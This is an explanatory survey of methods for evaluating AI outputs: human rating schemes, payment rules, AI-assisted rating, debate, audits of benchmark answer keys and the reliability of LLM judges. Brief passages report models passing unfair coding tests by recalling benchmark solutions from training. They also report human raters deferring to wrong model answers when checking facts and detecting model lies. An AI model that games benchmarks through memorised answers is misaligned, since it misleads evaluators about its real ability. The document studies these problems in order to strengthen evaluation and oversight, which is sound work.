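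In error span annotation, which Kocmi and colleagues propose, raters highlight errors and mark each as major or minor, but don't categorise them. They then score the whole passage from 0 to 100. The rater of the burrata sentence marked both words and gave it 70. Another sentence listed collards, kale and chard. Its translation turned the collards into cabbages and the chard into lard, and scored 17. If all these errors were major, both translations would score −10 under the MQM formula, although one has a single wrong verb and the other says that lard grows in a vegetable bed.

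Kocmi and colleagues compared the two methods on English-to-German translations from 13 sources, with different people using each method. To test accuracy, the researchers replaced a few words in some translations with random ones, as in "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense".

| | Error span annotation | MQM |
|---|---|---|
| Typical time per passage | 34 seconds | 49 seconds |
| Correlation between two groups' scores | 0.48 | 0.28 |
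| Correlation with the same raters' scores two months later | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Raters scored the damaged version lower | 86% | 78% |
| Raters marked the damaged words | 56% | 76% |

Error span annotation was faster than MQM and did not need MQM specialists, who cost twice as much per hour. It also led raters to lower the score for damage more often, but MQM raters were better at marking where the damage was. An evaluator who only wants to compare systems can use error span annotation, which is cheaper, while one who wants a list of faults to fix has reason to pay for MQM.

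The agreement figures overstate how well error span annotation did against MQM, because its two groups used the same software and saw the translations in the same order, while the two MQM groups did not. On a rank-based measure, MQM raters were more consistent with their own earlier scores (0.21 against 0.15), although the paper's text describes error span annotation as better throughout. The choice of raters also mattered more than the method. An earlier MQM team marked 3.4 errors per passage in the same translations, compared with 0.5 for the new MQM team.

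### Checking claims, and noticing what is missing

For factual outputs, the equivalent of marking errors is to split the text into atomic facts, which are claims small enough to be either true or false. Elangovan and colleagues recommend this because people are more inclined to believe fluent writing, and a bare claim has less style to influence them. In *LongEval* (2023), Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues tested a version of this idea on summaries of long documents. When raters judged a summary clause by clause instead of as a whole, the spread of their scores for faithfulness to the source fell from 18.5 to 6.8 points on a 100-point scale.

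Some of that improvement occurs simply because an average of many small judgements varies less than one large judgement. *CQA-Eval* showed that the method works better for judging correctness than for judging relevance.

Splitting an output into claims cannot reveal what the output leaves out. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this with LLM judges, not people, in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They took accurate notes of medical consultations, removed a fact from some, and added or altered a fact in others. The judges scored the flawed and original versions of each note. They scored the flawed version lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when it contained something false, but in only 50% to 63% when something was missing. Chance would give 50%.

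Listing the facts established in the consultation and checking whether each was in the note helped detect omissions, but rewording the question did not produce useful detection. One version of the list method caught 25% of notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete ones. Another caught 37% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. People may need the list less, since in a study cited by Fox and colleagues, physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors. But even a physician has to know what the note should contain, so it is sensible to write the list before reading the note.

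### What clearer rubrics change

A more detailed rubric does not necessarily bring judgements closer to the truth. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested this with LLM judges only. On news summaries, clarifying the rubric made the judges agree more with one another, but their agreement with expert ratings did not detectably change (difference −0.007, interval −0.037 to 0.021). On HealthBench, clarification had no detectable effect on agreement among the judges. Turning the rubric into a list of sub-criteria slightly lowered agreement among the judges on both datasets.

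A rubric can help more when the question is narrow. When Fox and colleagues had two language models grade how serious a missing medical fact was, agreement (kappa) was 0.18 without a written scale and 0.66 with one, although the models and some of the facts also differed. A clinician from outside the study used the same scale on a small sample of 12 findings, giving the same grade on nine and differing by one grade on the other three.

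In line with these results, Kraus and Kroll recommend strict rules for things that anyone can observe, such as whether a document contains a name, and looser instructions for concepts that people understand but cannot define exactly, such as offensiveness. Pilot runs help to find gaps in either kind. Even the question "Is there a dog in this image?", which Elangovan and colleagues take from earlier research, leaves raters unsure whether to count toy dogs, wolves or a tail at the edge of the picture. Elangovan and colleagues describe a procedure in which some workers collect such cases and the researchers add rulings on them to the instructions before the real labelling begins.

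### Letting a formula do the weighing

Psychologists have known for decades that simple formulas combine raters' scores for separate qualities better than people do. Even a formula that copies a person's own weights tends to be more accurate than that person. Karelaia and Hogarth calculated that, across the 259 task environments in their meta-analysis, such formulas would have a mean validity (correlation with the truth) of 0.64, compared with 0.55 for the judges.

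The formula copies the judge's mistaken weights but applies them the same way every time. A judge can still be more accurate than the formula by knowing something it leaves out. On the meta-analysis's average figures, that would require a correlation of about 0.35 between the part of people's judgements that the formula doesn't capture and the part of the truth that the cues don't predict. The actual average correlation was 0.05.

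Consistency is so valuable that the weights can be almost arbitrary. *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency* (Yu and Kuncel, 2020) used records of 847 candidates for management jobs. Psychologists with doctorates had scored each candidate on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, and then given an overall rating. Yu and Kuncel replaced the overall rating with a weighted sum of the seven scores, using random positive weights. They did this 10,000 times for each of three groups of candidates and compared the results with supervisors' later ratings of job performance.

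| Correlation with job performance | Company A | Company B, first group | Company B, second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists' overall rating | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Random weights, new ones for each candidate | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Random weights, the same for every candidate | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Simple sum of the seven scores | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Best possible weights | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

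Random weights that stayed the same for every candidate beat the psychologists in 77% of simulations at Company A and in all of them at Company B. At Company B, the psychologists did little better than someone who used new random weights for each candidate. Yu and Kuncel found the best weights using the same candidates they tested them on, so the last row overstates how well those weights would work on new candidates. The simple sum avoids this problem because it needs no fitting.

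The formulas still relied on human judgement, because the seven scores came from the same psychologists. The lesson for evaluators is to ask people to score each quality and use a computer to add up the scores. All the correlations are low, partly because the supervisors' ratings used as the standard are themselves unreliable.

Adding up ratings of an AI output lets good qualities compensate for bad ones, so evaluators need a rule that some faults, such as a dangerous dose in a medical answer, fail the output whatever its total. A formula also misses anything raters did not record. Kocmi and colleagues applied the MQM penalties to the errors that raters marked in error span annotation. The resulting scores matched the earlier MQM team's scores less well than the raters' own overall scores did (0.17 against 0.23 in one group, and 0.24 against 0.25 in the other). The comparison should have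 favoured the formula, because the earlier team's scores came from the same penalties. In their overall scores, the raters had probably taken account of things they had not marked.

### Second looks and second opinions

Raters miss errors, and a second review catches some of them. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) gave professional translators finished sets of error marks to correct. Some received their own marks, some a colleague's and some a machine's, and none were told which. Those reviewing their own marks kept more than 80% of them unchanged and added 30% to 41% more, while those reviewing a colleague's added 55% to 59%.

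Reviewing existing marks also raised agreement between raters. For English to German, pairs of raters who had marked translations once ranked two translations the same way about 57% of the time, compared with about 65% for pairs who had reviewed existing marks. For Chinese to English, agreement rose from about 53% to 57%. The researchers compared only people who had not seen each other's marks, so copying cannot explain the increase. They did not test whether the extra time would be better spent on another independent rater.

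The researchers tested whether reviewers trusted existing marks too much by planting false ones, each labelling a random word or two as a major error. Reviewers left 13% of these unchanged in one language pair and 25% in the other. Most reviewers left far fewer, but one left 79%, so planting a few false marks is an easy way to find reviewers who approve whatever they are given.

Discussion is riskier, because people may follow whoever speaks first or loudest. In 2011, Jan Lorenz and colleagues had 144 students answer factual questions repeatedly. When the students could see one another's estimates, the estimates moved closer together without becoming more accurate as a group. The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed for expert forecasts, is meant to keep the information from a discussion and remove the social pressure:

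1. Each expert answers alone and gives reasons.
2. A coordinator circulates the answers and reasons without names.
3. Each expert answers again, alone, and may change their mind.
4. The coordinator repeats this until answers stop changing, then takes the average or median.

Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments on the Delphi method in 1999. Delphi groups were more accurate than the average of separate first answers in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and less accurate in one, with two ties. Most of the tasks were forecasts or factual estimates, which are quite different from grading an essay. Whatever form the discussion takes, evaluators should save the first answers so that they can still measure reliability.

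Adjudication takes fewer judgements than a majority vote of three, because a third person judges only the items on which the first two raters disagree. Suppose there are two possible labels and everyone errs independently on 20% of items. The first two raters disagree on 32% of items, and the adjudicator gets a fifth of those wrong, which is 6.4% of all items. The first two raters are both wrong on another 4%, so the total error rate is 10.4%. A majority vote of three has the same error rate but needs 3 judgements per item instead of 2.32.

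Having an adjudicator settle disagreements between two raters works only if the adjudicator decides without seeing who gave which label or why. It also leaves every shared error uncorrected, since nobody reviews the items on which the two raters agree. Sending the adjudicator a random sample of those items would show how common shared errors are.

### Paying for honest answers

Paid raters may give the answer they expect others to give, especially if their pay depends on agreement. In 2004, the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed a payment rule, which he called the Bayesian truth serum, that makes honesty the better strategy even when nobody knows the correct answer.

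Suppose 100 raters answer whether a report misrepresents one of its sources. Each also predicts what share of the others will say yes. Forty say yes, and on average they predict that 30% will. The other 60 say no and predict 15%. The rule works as follows:

1. Find the actual share for each answer, which is 40% yes and 60% no.
2. Find the average prediction for each answer. The rule uses a geometric mean, which gives 19.8% for yes and 78.7% for no.
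3. Give each rater an information score, which is the logarithm of the actual share divided by the average prediction for the answer they chose.
4. Add a prediction score, which is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for a poor one.

| | Raters who said yes | Raters who said no |
|---|---|---|
| Information score | ln(0.40 / 0.198) = 0.70 | ln(0.60 / 0.787) = −0.27 |
| Prediction score | −0.02 | −0.18 |
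| Total | 0.68 | −0.45 |

Although the raters who said yes are a minority, they earn more because their answer was more common than people expected. Raters can expect to earn more by answering honestly because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. A rater who has noticed the misrepresentation will give a higher estimate of how many others noticed it than a rater who missed it will. Each rater should therefore expect their own true opinion to turn out more common than the crowd predicts. Prelec proved that answering honestly is the best strategy if everyone else is honest too, the crowd is large and people start from similar background beliefs.

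There is some evidence that such payments help ordinary raters. Aaron Shaw, John Horton and Daniel Chen tried a range of incentives on crowdworkers analysing website content, and reported in 2011 that workers were more accurate when their pay depended on thinking about their peers' answers. Most of the other incentives had weak effects.

The payment rewards honesty, so a rater fooled by a persuasive report will be paid for an honest but wrong answer. A later method by Prelec and colleagues uses the same predictions to look for the correct answer, by choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted. In the example, it would choose yes, even though only 40% voted for it. The method made 21% fewer errors than majority voting on questions about topics that included state capitals, skin lesions and art prices. It could help with the misleading items that a majority usually gets wrong,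 but only if some raters know the answer and realise that most others don't.

### Help from an AI model

AI can save raters time by pointing out possible errors. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024), GPT-4 marked errors, then professional translators corrected the marks and scored the passage. The time per passage fell only from 58 to 52 seconds, but the final annotations marked more than three times as many errors, and the time per error fell from 71 to 31 seconds. Raters also agreed more with each other, partly because they started from the same marks.

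The researchers tested accuracy with damaged translations, making sure that the AI had not marked the damage. Raters with AI help marked it 71% of the time, compared with 56% for those without, so they had not simply accepted what the AI marked. But their scores reflected the damage less reliably, because they gave the damaged version a lower score 76% of the time, compared with 86% for those without help.

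*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026) reports the largest trial on AI safety tasks. The trial collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions with known answers. The tasks included checking facts, spotting lies by a model and recognising unsafe plans. Three people answered each question, and the most common answer counted.

Some raters saw three possible answers, with reasons, from Claude Sonnet in random order. Others worked with Gemini, which split the task into parts, filled in those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

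| Correct answers | No help | Three answers from Sonnet | Parts filled in by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Questions Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | – |
| Questions Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | – | 21.8% |

With help from the models, raters' overall accuracy hardly changed. It rose by 7 to 12 points on questions the models got right but fell sharply on questions they got wrong. People corrected Sonnet on 12.7% of all questions without help, but on only about 7% with Sonnet's help. This makes the assisted answers a worse reference standard, because an evaluator who used them to score Sonnet would miss more of its mistakes.

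Offering alternatives did not prevent this. On the lie-detection questions, when Sonnet preferred a wrong answer but the right one was also on the list, only 11% of raters who picked from the list chose the right one. Nothing on the screen had shown them which answer Sonnet preferred. Raters also recognised only 81% to 85% of unsafe plans, down from 90%.

The effect varied widely by task. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when different groups of people should be treated differently, but Sonnet's answers lowered it by 26 points on a fact-checking task. Each condition had different raters, and the researchers did not assign them at random. On two of the datasets, the assistants could not search the web, while the comparison models could. These differences could explain part of the results, but the pattern is what one would expect if people defer to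 a model's answers.

The researchers also tried choosing between the human's answer and the model's for each question. Perfect choices between Sonnet and unassisted people would have reached 78%. The best actual rules for choosing averaged 0.3 points below whichever source was better alone, because neither people's confidence nor the models' was a good enough guide to who was right.

In a debate, two people or models argue for opposite answers and a rater decides between them, which is meant to keep the rater from being swayed by one side's persuasiveness. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues had judges answer questions about stories they could not read. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between two people who could read the story, and 74% when only one person argued, for an answer that might be wrong. Akbir Khan and colleagues ran similar debates between language models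 in 2024, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no help.

In both studies, debaters could show the judge passages that software had confirmed were in the story. This gave judges new evidence as well as arguments, which may be why these results are better than those of experiments in which a single model argues its case. Shi, Christ and colleagues conclude from earlier work that debate helps mainly when the debaters know something the judge does not. They also report that AI-written critiques helped people detect errors, but that people and AI together did no better than the AI alone. The most promising help they cite is a search tool that gives raters evidence but withholds the model's verdict. Raters who used it relied on the AI more appropriately.

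### A protocol for one long report

Suppose a model has written a report for a town council on whether to replace the gas boilers in the town's schools with heat pumps, and the report makes 60 checkable claims. An evaluator could judge it as follows (the numbers are invented).

1. **Set the standard before reading.** Two heating engineers separately list what the report has to cover, then merge their lists into 12 points. They define minor and major errors in writing and test the instructions on two other reports. They also fix the formula: 50% accuracy, 30% coverage and 20% clarity, with any major error failing the report.
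2. **Plant errors.** The evaluator adds ten false claims, making 70.
3. **Check the claims independently.** Two other engineers each judge all 70 claims and the 12 points. A search tool finds relevant passages for them but gives no verdict. The next day, each reviews their own marks.
4. **Adjudicate blind.** The engineers disagree on 14 claims. A third engineer judges these, mixed with six of the 56 on which the first two agreed, without seeing any earlier marks. That makes 160 judgements of claims, compared with 210 if all three had checked everything. If the third engineer rejects any of the six, the evaluator sends over more of the agreed claims.
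5. **Compare for clarity.** The evaluator removes the planted errors. Three council employees read the report next to two others on the same question, in random order, and score each from 0 to 100 on a scale with written descriptions. The report averages 80.
6. **Calculate the score.** The engineers found errors in six of the 60 real claims, so accuracy is 90%. The report covers nine of the 12 points, or 75%. The total is 0.5 × 90 + 0.3 × 75 + 0.2 × 80 = 83.5. But one of the six errors is major, because the report counts the savings on gas twice and its recommendation depends on them. The report fails, and the evaluator publishes both the total and the reason.
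7. **Estimate what the engineers missed.** They caught seven of the ten planted errors. If they caught real errors at the same rate, the report contains about nine errors instead of six, which lowers accuracy to about 86% and the total to about 81. Ten planted errors are too few for a precise correction, since the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 90%. An evaluator with several reports to judge should plant errors in all of them and pool the results.

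## What audits of benchmarks and LLM judges show

Most benchmarks reach their users without an estimate of how many reference answers are wrong. An audit can supply one afterwards:

1. Auditors draw a random sample of items.
2. New experts answer them without seeing the answer key.
3. Someone with more time and better sources traces each dispute to its cause. The key may be wrong, the question may have several right answers, the scoring software may reject a right answer, or the new expert may be mistaken.
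4. The auditors correct the items and score the models again.

Many auditors check the items that models fail instead of a random sample, because this finds more mistakes for the same effort. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a test of statistical reasoning, rechecked the multiple-choice questions that at most one model had answered correctly. On a high-school exam, two of the 25 questions had the wrong answer in the key. Checking only failed items finds errors in the key that lowered models' scores, but it misses errors that raised scores because the models gave the same wrong answer as the key.

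### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) describes a benchmark of 2,500 difficult questions by subject experts. The organisers kept a question only if leading models failed it, which also favours questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and models can answer 80% of the other 950. The filter removes 760 sound questions but keeps all 50 bad ones, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. The share of questions with wrong keys rises from 5% to 21% (50 of 240). If models can answer 90% of the sound questions, it rises to 34%.

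Expert reviewers were supposed to catch such questions, but they did not have to verify an answer's full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, later used one of its agents and outside experts to audit the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about half, and that the rest depended on interpretation.

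A forum post about the audit, *About 30% of Humanity’s Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, quotes a question about which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The answer key lists oganesson. The auditors objected that only five atoms of it have ever been made, that it is probably a solid, and that papers on the Earth's noble gases don't include it.

The organisers then ran their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, and estimated expert disagreement at 18%. The figure rises to 25% if a single dissenting reviewer is enough to flag a question, a rule closer to FutureHouse's method. Much of the gap between the two audits may therefore come from how each decided when to overrule the answer key.

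Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and the reasoning behind the answer, and several models attempted the question eight times. In-house experts then made the final decision and accepted 668 questions unchanged. Two teams independently proposed repairs for the flawed questions, which led to 1,143 corrected questions. The other 689 remained uncertain.

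Those counts overstate the effect on scores, because some repairs changed only the reasoning, which benchmark users don't score. Judging by the published gains, the repairs appear to have changed the question or answer for about a quarter of the text-only set. The table shows how accuracy changed on the whole text-only set and on that quarter.

| Model | All questions, before → after | Repaired questions, before → after |
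|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% → 48.2% | 19.0% → 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% → 46.8% | 20.0% → 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% → 43.3% | 14.4% → 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% → 38.8% | 14.2% → 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% → 38.2% | 14.2% → 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% → 36.4% | 7.9% → 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% → 29.0% | 8.3% → 43.1% |

The corrections broke a tie but otherwise left the overall order of the models unchanged. However, they cut Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 from 7.1 points to 4.9, and GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first on the repaired questions. Before the repairs, Gemini had matched the answer key on more of these questions than GPT-5.2 had. Some of those matches were probably right answers to badly worded questions, but where the key was wrong, a model that matched it got a point for a wrong answer.

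Models helped to find errors and suggest corrections for the new answer key, so the key is not independent of models like those it scores. If experts leaned towards answers that several models had given, the corrected scores are too high. Zhai and colleagues also work for Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, although Qwen3-Max's gain of 8.2 points is similar to the other models' gains.

### SWE-bench Verified

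SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems from real software projects, uses automated tests as its standard. For each problem, a model has to write a patch, a change to the code that fixes the problem. The patch counts as correct if it passes all the tests, which the model cannot see. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, 93 developers screened the problems for unfair tests, and three reviewed each problem. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were still faulty after this screening.

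OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) suggests a higher figure. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported.

| Flaw | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests demand details that a correct solution doesn't need | 35.5% |
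| Tests check for features that the problem doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |
| Total | 59.4% |

In one case, the tests required a function called "get_annotation". The problem description never mentioned that name, so a correct patch that used another name failed. In another case, the original programmer had fixed three faults at once. The problem description covered only one of them, but the tests checked all three.

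The 59.4% applies to problems chosen for being hard, and amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved every problem except these would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, only 2.7 points lower, which left little further progress to measure.

OpenAI did not rescore models with corrected tests, so the audit doesn't show whether the models' ranking would change, but it gives a reason to suspect that it might. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the problem description didn't call for, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. All the models OpenAI examined could reproduce some of the original solutions or problem descriptions. A model that has seen more of the benchmark in training can pass unfair tests that a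 model that is better at programming would fail.

Tests can also be too lenient. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by the AI evaluation group METR, four maintainers of projects in the benchmark reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what had written them. METR estimates that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass the tests. Some of the rejected patches had poor style, but others didn't fix the problem or broke other code. METR also found that GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than Anthropic's models', so a standard that includes quality could rank models differently than the tests do.

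The maintainers were also an imperfect standard, accepting only 68% of 47 human-written patches that their projects had already merged. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns 34% into 50%. This corrects for good patches that maintainers reject but not for bad ones that they accept. If they also accepted 10% of bad patches, the corrected figure would be (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10), or 41%.

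In METR's study, maintainers also reviewed patches that had failed the tests and found valid ones for only 1 of 27 problems, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit. But a patch can fail an unfair test and still be bad for other reasons, and METR's sample was not limited to problems that a strong model kept failing. With only 27 problems, the true rate could be as high as 19%.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that software flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of the tasks to be broken, while panels of five engineers judged 249 to be broken. The engineers identified tests that let incomplete solutions pass in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents and researcher.

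OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. The best model had passed 80.3% of the tasks, which must include at least a third of the broken ones. The true number of broken tasks may be higher, because neither the agents nor the engineers reviewed the 445 tasks that the software had not flagged.

### What an LLM judge inherits from its validation

To validate an LLM judge, developers usually have people label a sample of outputs and measure how closely the judge agrees with them. If agreement is high, they use the judge to score the remaining outputs. Any flaws in the human labels make this comparison less reliable, and errors that the judge shares with the raters count as agreement.

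In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Sentiment Analysis in Pregnancy-Related Weight Discussions*, two experts labelled the sentiment of Reddit posts and then settled their disagreements. On 150 test posts, Gemini 3 Flash differed from the final label more often where the experts had disagreed (46% of cases) than where they had agreed (26%). Either the disputed posts were harder for everyone or their final labels were less reliable, so the 52 differences should not all be counted as clear mistakes by the model.

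*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest comparison. It tested 11 models on 20 datasets with more than 70,000 human-labelled items, covering tasks such as translation, dialogue and safety. GPT-4o had the best averages, with a kappa of 0.28 for labels and a correlation of 0.50 for ratings, but its results varied widely between tasks. Its kappa was 0.84 for recognising which of two answers followed an instruction and 0.01 for medical safety. The medical safety result is partly due to the scoring method, because models often refused to label sensitive items and the researchers replaced invalid replies with random labels.

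For ratings, all the models correlated more closely with non-experts than with experts, so a developer could get a better validation result by hiring less qualified raters. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts and models may both rely on surface features, though they did not test this. The models in the study are now old, but its advice to validate a judge separately for each task doesn't depend on their abilities.

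More recent judges also vary by task. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with a panel of four radiologists on 90.5% of 1,200 ratings. It rated an inaccurate response as accurate twice, or in 0.17% of all responses, but the share of inaccurate responses it missed depends on how many responses were inaccurate.

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Clinical Audiology (AUDIOLOGYBENCH)* reports a worse result. Two audiologists agreed closely on the grades of 50 answers (weighted kappa of 0.85), which made their consensus a stable standard, but the LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.5, agreed with it only weakly (0.31). In a further check of 80 answers to questions with images, the judge found 19 of the 26 critical errors and raised 34 false alarms.

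### Consistency and consensus among LLM judges

An LLM judge, like a person, can give different verdicts on the same task. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, gave three open-weight models the same judging tasks three times with identical instructions. They measured each model's agreement with itself across the runs using Krippendorff's alpha.

| Judge | Is a summary consistent with its source? | Which conversation is better? |
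|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.79 | 0.56 |

When judging a pair of conversations three times, even Qwen 3, the most consistent judge, gave the same verdict each time in only 61.3% of cases. Benchmark scores based on a single run of such a judge will partly reflect chance.

Developers can make a model give the same answer each time by turning off the random sampling it uses to choose words. On the summaries, this slightly lowered every judge's accuracy, while taking the majority of three runs raised it (from 79.4% to 80.6% for Qwen 3). Consistency is also weak evidence that a judge is right. The two small judges in Tiwari's study gave identical scores in all three runs for 97% and 92% of answers, but their scores correlated with the human average at only 0.28 and 0.34.

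Using several LLM judges doesn't necessarily help, because they can share an opinion that people don't. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five judges, including GPT-4 and Grok 4, with three human raters on 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. The first three columns of figures are average correlations between pairs. The last column applies the correction for attenuation to estimate how closely a very large panel of judges would agree with a very large panel of people.

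| What they rated | Two people | Two judges | A judge and a person | Two very large panels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| Made-up content | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Natural language | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.58 |

If LLM judges and people differed only through random error, the values in the last column would be close to 1. On natural language, the judges agreed with one another as much as people did, but they were partly rating something different from what people rated. The gap between judges and people was much smaller on task quality, where raters could verify the requirements.

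These correlations don't show who was right. Native speakers are probably the better standard for judging whether a sentence sounds natural, but whether an answer contains made-up content is a question of fact, and people could make the same mistakes about it.

Chung and Freienthal (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, also found that the choice of judge made little difference, with six judges giving nearly identical results on Finnish dialogues. They report that a judge's rankings of six models for coherence were not consistent across Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian. However, their published average scores put the models in almost the same order in all three languages, so the evidence for this inconsistency is weak.

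### Why matching human agreement is not enough

Developers often consider a judge good enough when it agrees with people as often as people agree with one another. This standard can fail. For example, suppose 80 of 100 pass-or-fail items are ordinary, and each person gets each one right with probability 0.9. The other 20 are misleading, and each person gets each one right with probability 0.1.

| | Accuracy | Agreement with one person |
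|---|---|---|
| Another person | 74% | 82% |
| Judge A: right on 87.5% of ordinary items, wrong on every misleading one | 70% | 82% |
| Judge B: right on 90% of both kinds | 90% | 69% |

Judge A passes the test because it matches the human agreement rate exactly, even though it is less accurate than a person, while Judge B fails despite being far more accurate than a person.

The comparison can also unfairly favour the judge, because an average of several people's scores is easier to match than one person's score. On task quality, Mukherjee and colleagues' judges correlated at 0.52 with the average of three raters but only 0.42 with one rater at a time, while two raters correlated at 0.47 with each other. To compare them fairly, the researchers also held out one rater and scored both that rater and the judges against the average of the other two. On average, the judges then did worse than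 the held-out rater, although the best judge did slightly better on task quality.

### Tests, outcomes and proofs

Evaluators can rely less on raters by using a standard that can be checked by a computer or against later events, but people still have to decide what the standard should be.

| Standard | What it settles | What it leaves to people |
|---|---|---|
| Executed tests | Whether the code passes | Whether the tests cover everything the task asks for, and nothing else |
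| Real-world outcomes | What happened after someone used the output | Which outcome matters, and whether the output caused it |
| Computer-checked proofs | Whether every step follows | Whether the formal statement means what its writer intended |

Tests are easy to repeat and aren't affected by fatigue, but they can overstate or understate performance. A 2025 review of benchmarks for AI agents, quoted in a comment on *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, gives an example of each. KernelBench, which tests low-level code, overstated correctness by about 31% because it lacked tests of unusual inputs. Part of OSWorld, which tests how well agents use computers, understated performance by 28% because websites had changed and the scoring software no longer worked.

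Outcomes can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. If a patch causes crashes six months later, it was faulty however many reviewers approved it. But outcomes arrive late and have other causes. A patient who recovers after following a chatbot's advice might have recovered anyway, so the evaluator needs a comparison group. Some outcomes are also human judgements. For example, whether a patch is merged depends on a maintainer's decision, and the maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about a third of the patches that had already been merged.

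Computer-checked proofs depend least on human judgement. A mathematician writes the theorem in a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks each step of the proof. A person still has to check that the theorem and its definitions are stated correctly. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. If the formal version left out "positive", it would be false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. The program would then accept a valid disproof of that version, even though Fermat's theorem is true.

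### When models outperform the raters

Many important questions have answers that no test or proof can check. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues had AI agents work on two research questions from unpublished studies. The agents handled all the engineering, but the studies' original authors rejected both results. A program can check whether an experiment ran, but not whether it was the right experiment or whether the conclusion follows from it.

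The original authors were unusually well placed to judge the agents' work because they had worked on the same questions, but they may have preferred their own approach. Two questions are also too few to show how often agents fail at such work. A stronger test would have other specialists judge the agents' work and the authors' work without knowing which was which.

If agents became better researchers than the specialists, a rejection could mean either that the work was bad or that the specialists had failed to see why it was good. Their unaided verdict would no longer be a dependable standard, but they could still check evidence. All 12 raters of the teaching videos missed the error about meiosis, but anyone could confirm it in a textbook once an AI system had pointed it out. Auditors of answer keys work in the same way when they let models find possible errors and then look up the sources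 themselves.

A research result can also imply predictions that others can test. If an agent concludes that a new training method improves accuracy by three points, another laboratory can train a model with that method and measure the difference. The laboratory doesn't need to understand how the agent found the method, though people still have to decide whether the measure of accuracy is worth improving.

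Contradictions can reveal a model's errors even when nobody can establish the right answer. If a model gives incompatible answers to two versions of the same question, at least one is wrong. A model that does this on 10% of such pairs must be wrong on at least 5% of its answers in those pairs. This sets a minimum error rate without human labels, but it misses every mistake the model makes consistently.

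None of these methods can show that a model has better taste in essays or jokes than people do. If the aim is to please readers, the standard is what readers prefer after reflection, and a model that scores higher on some other measure has not outperformed those readers.
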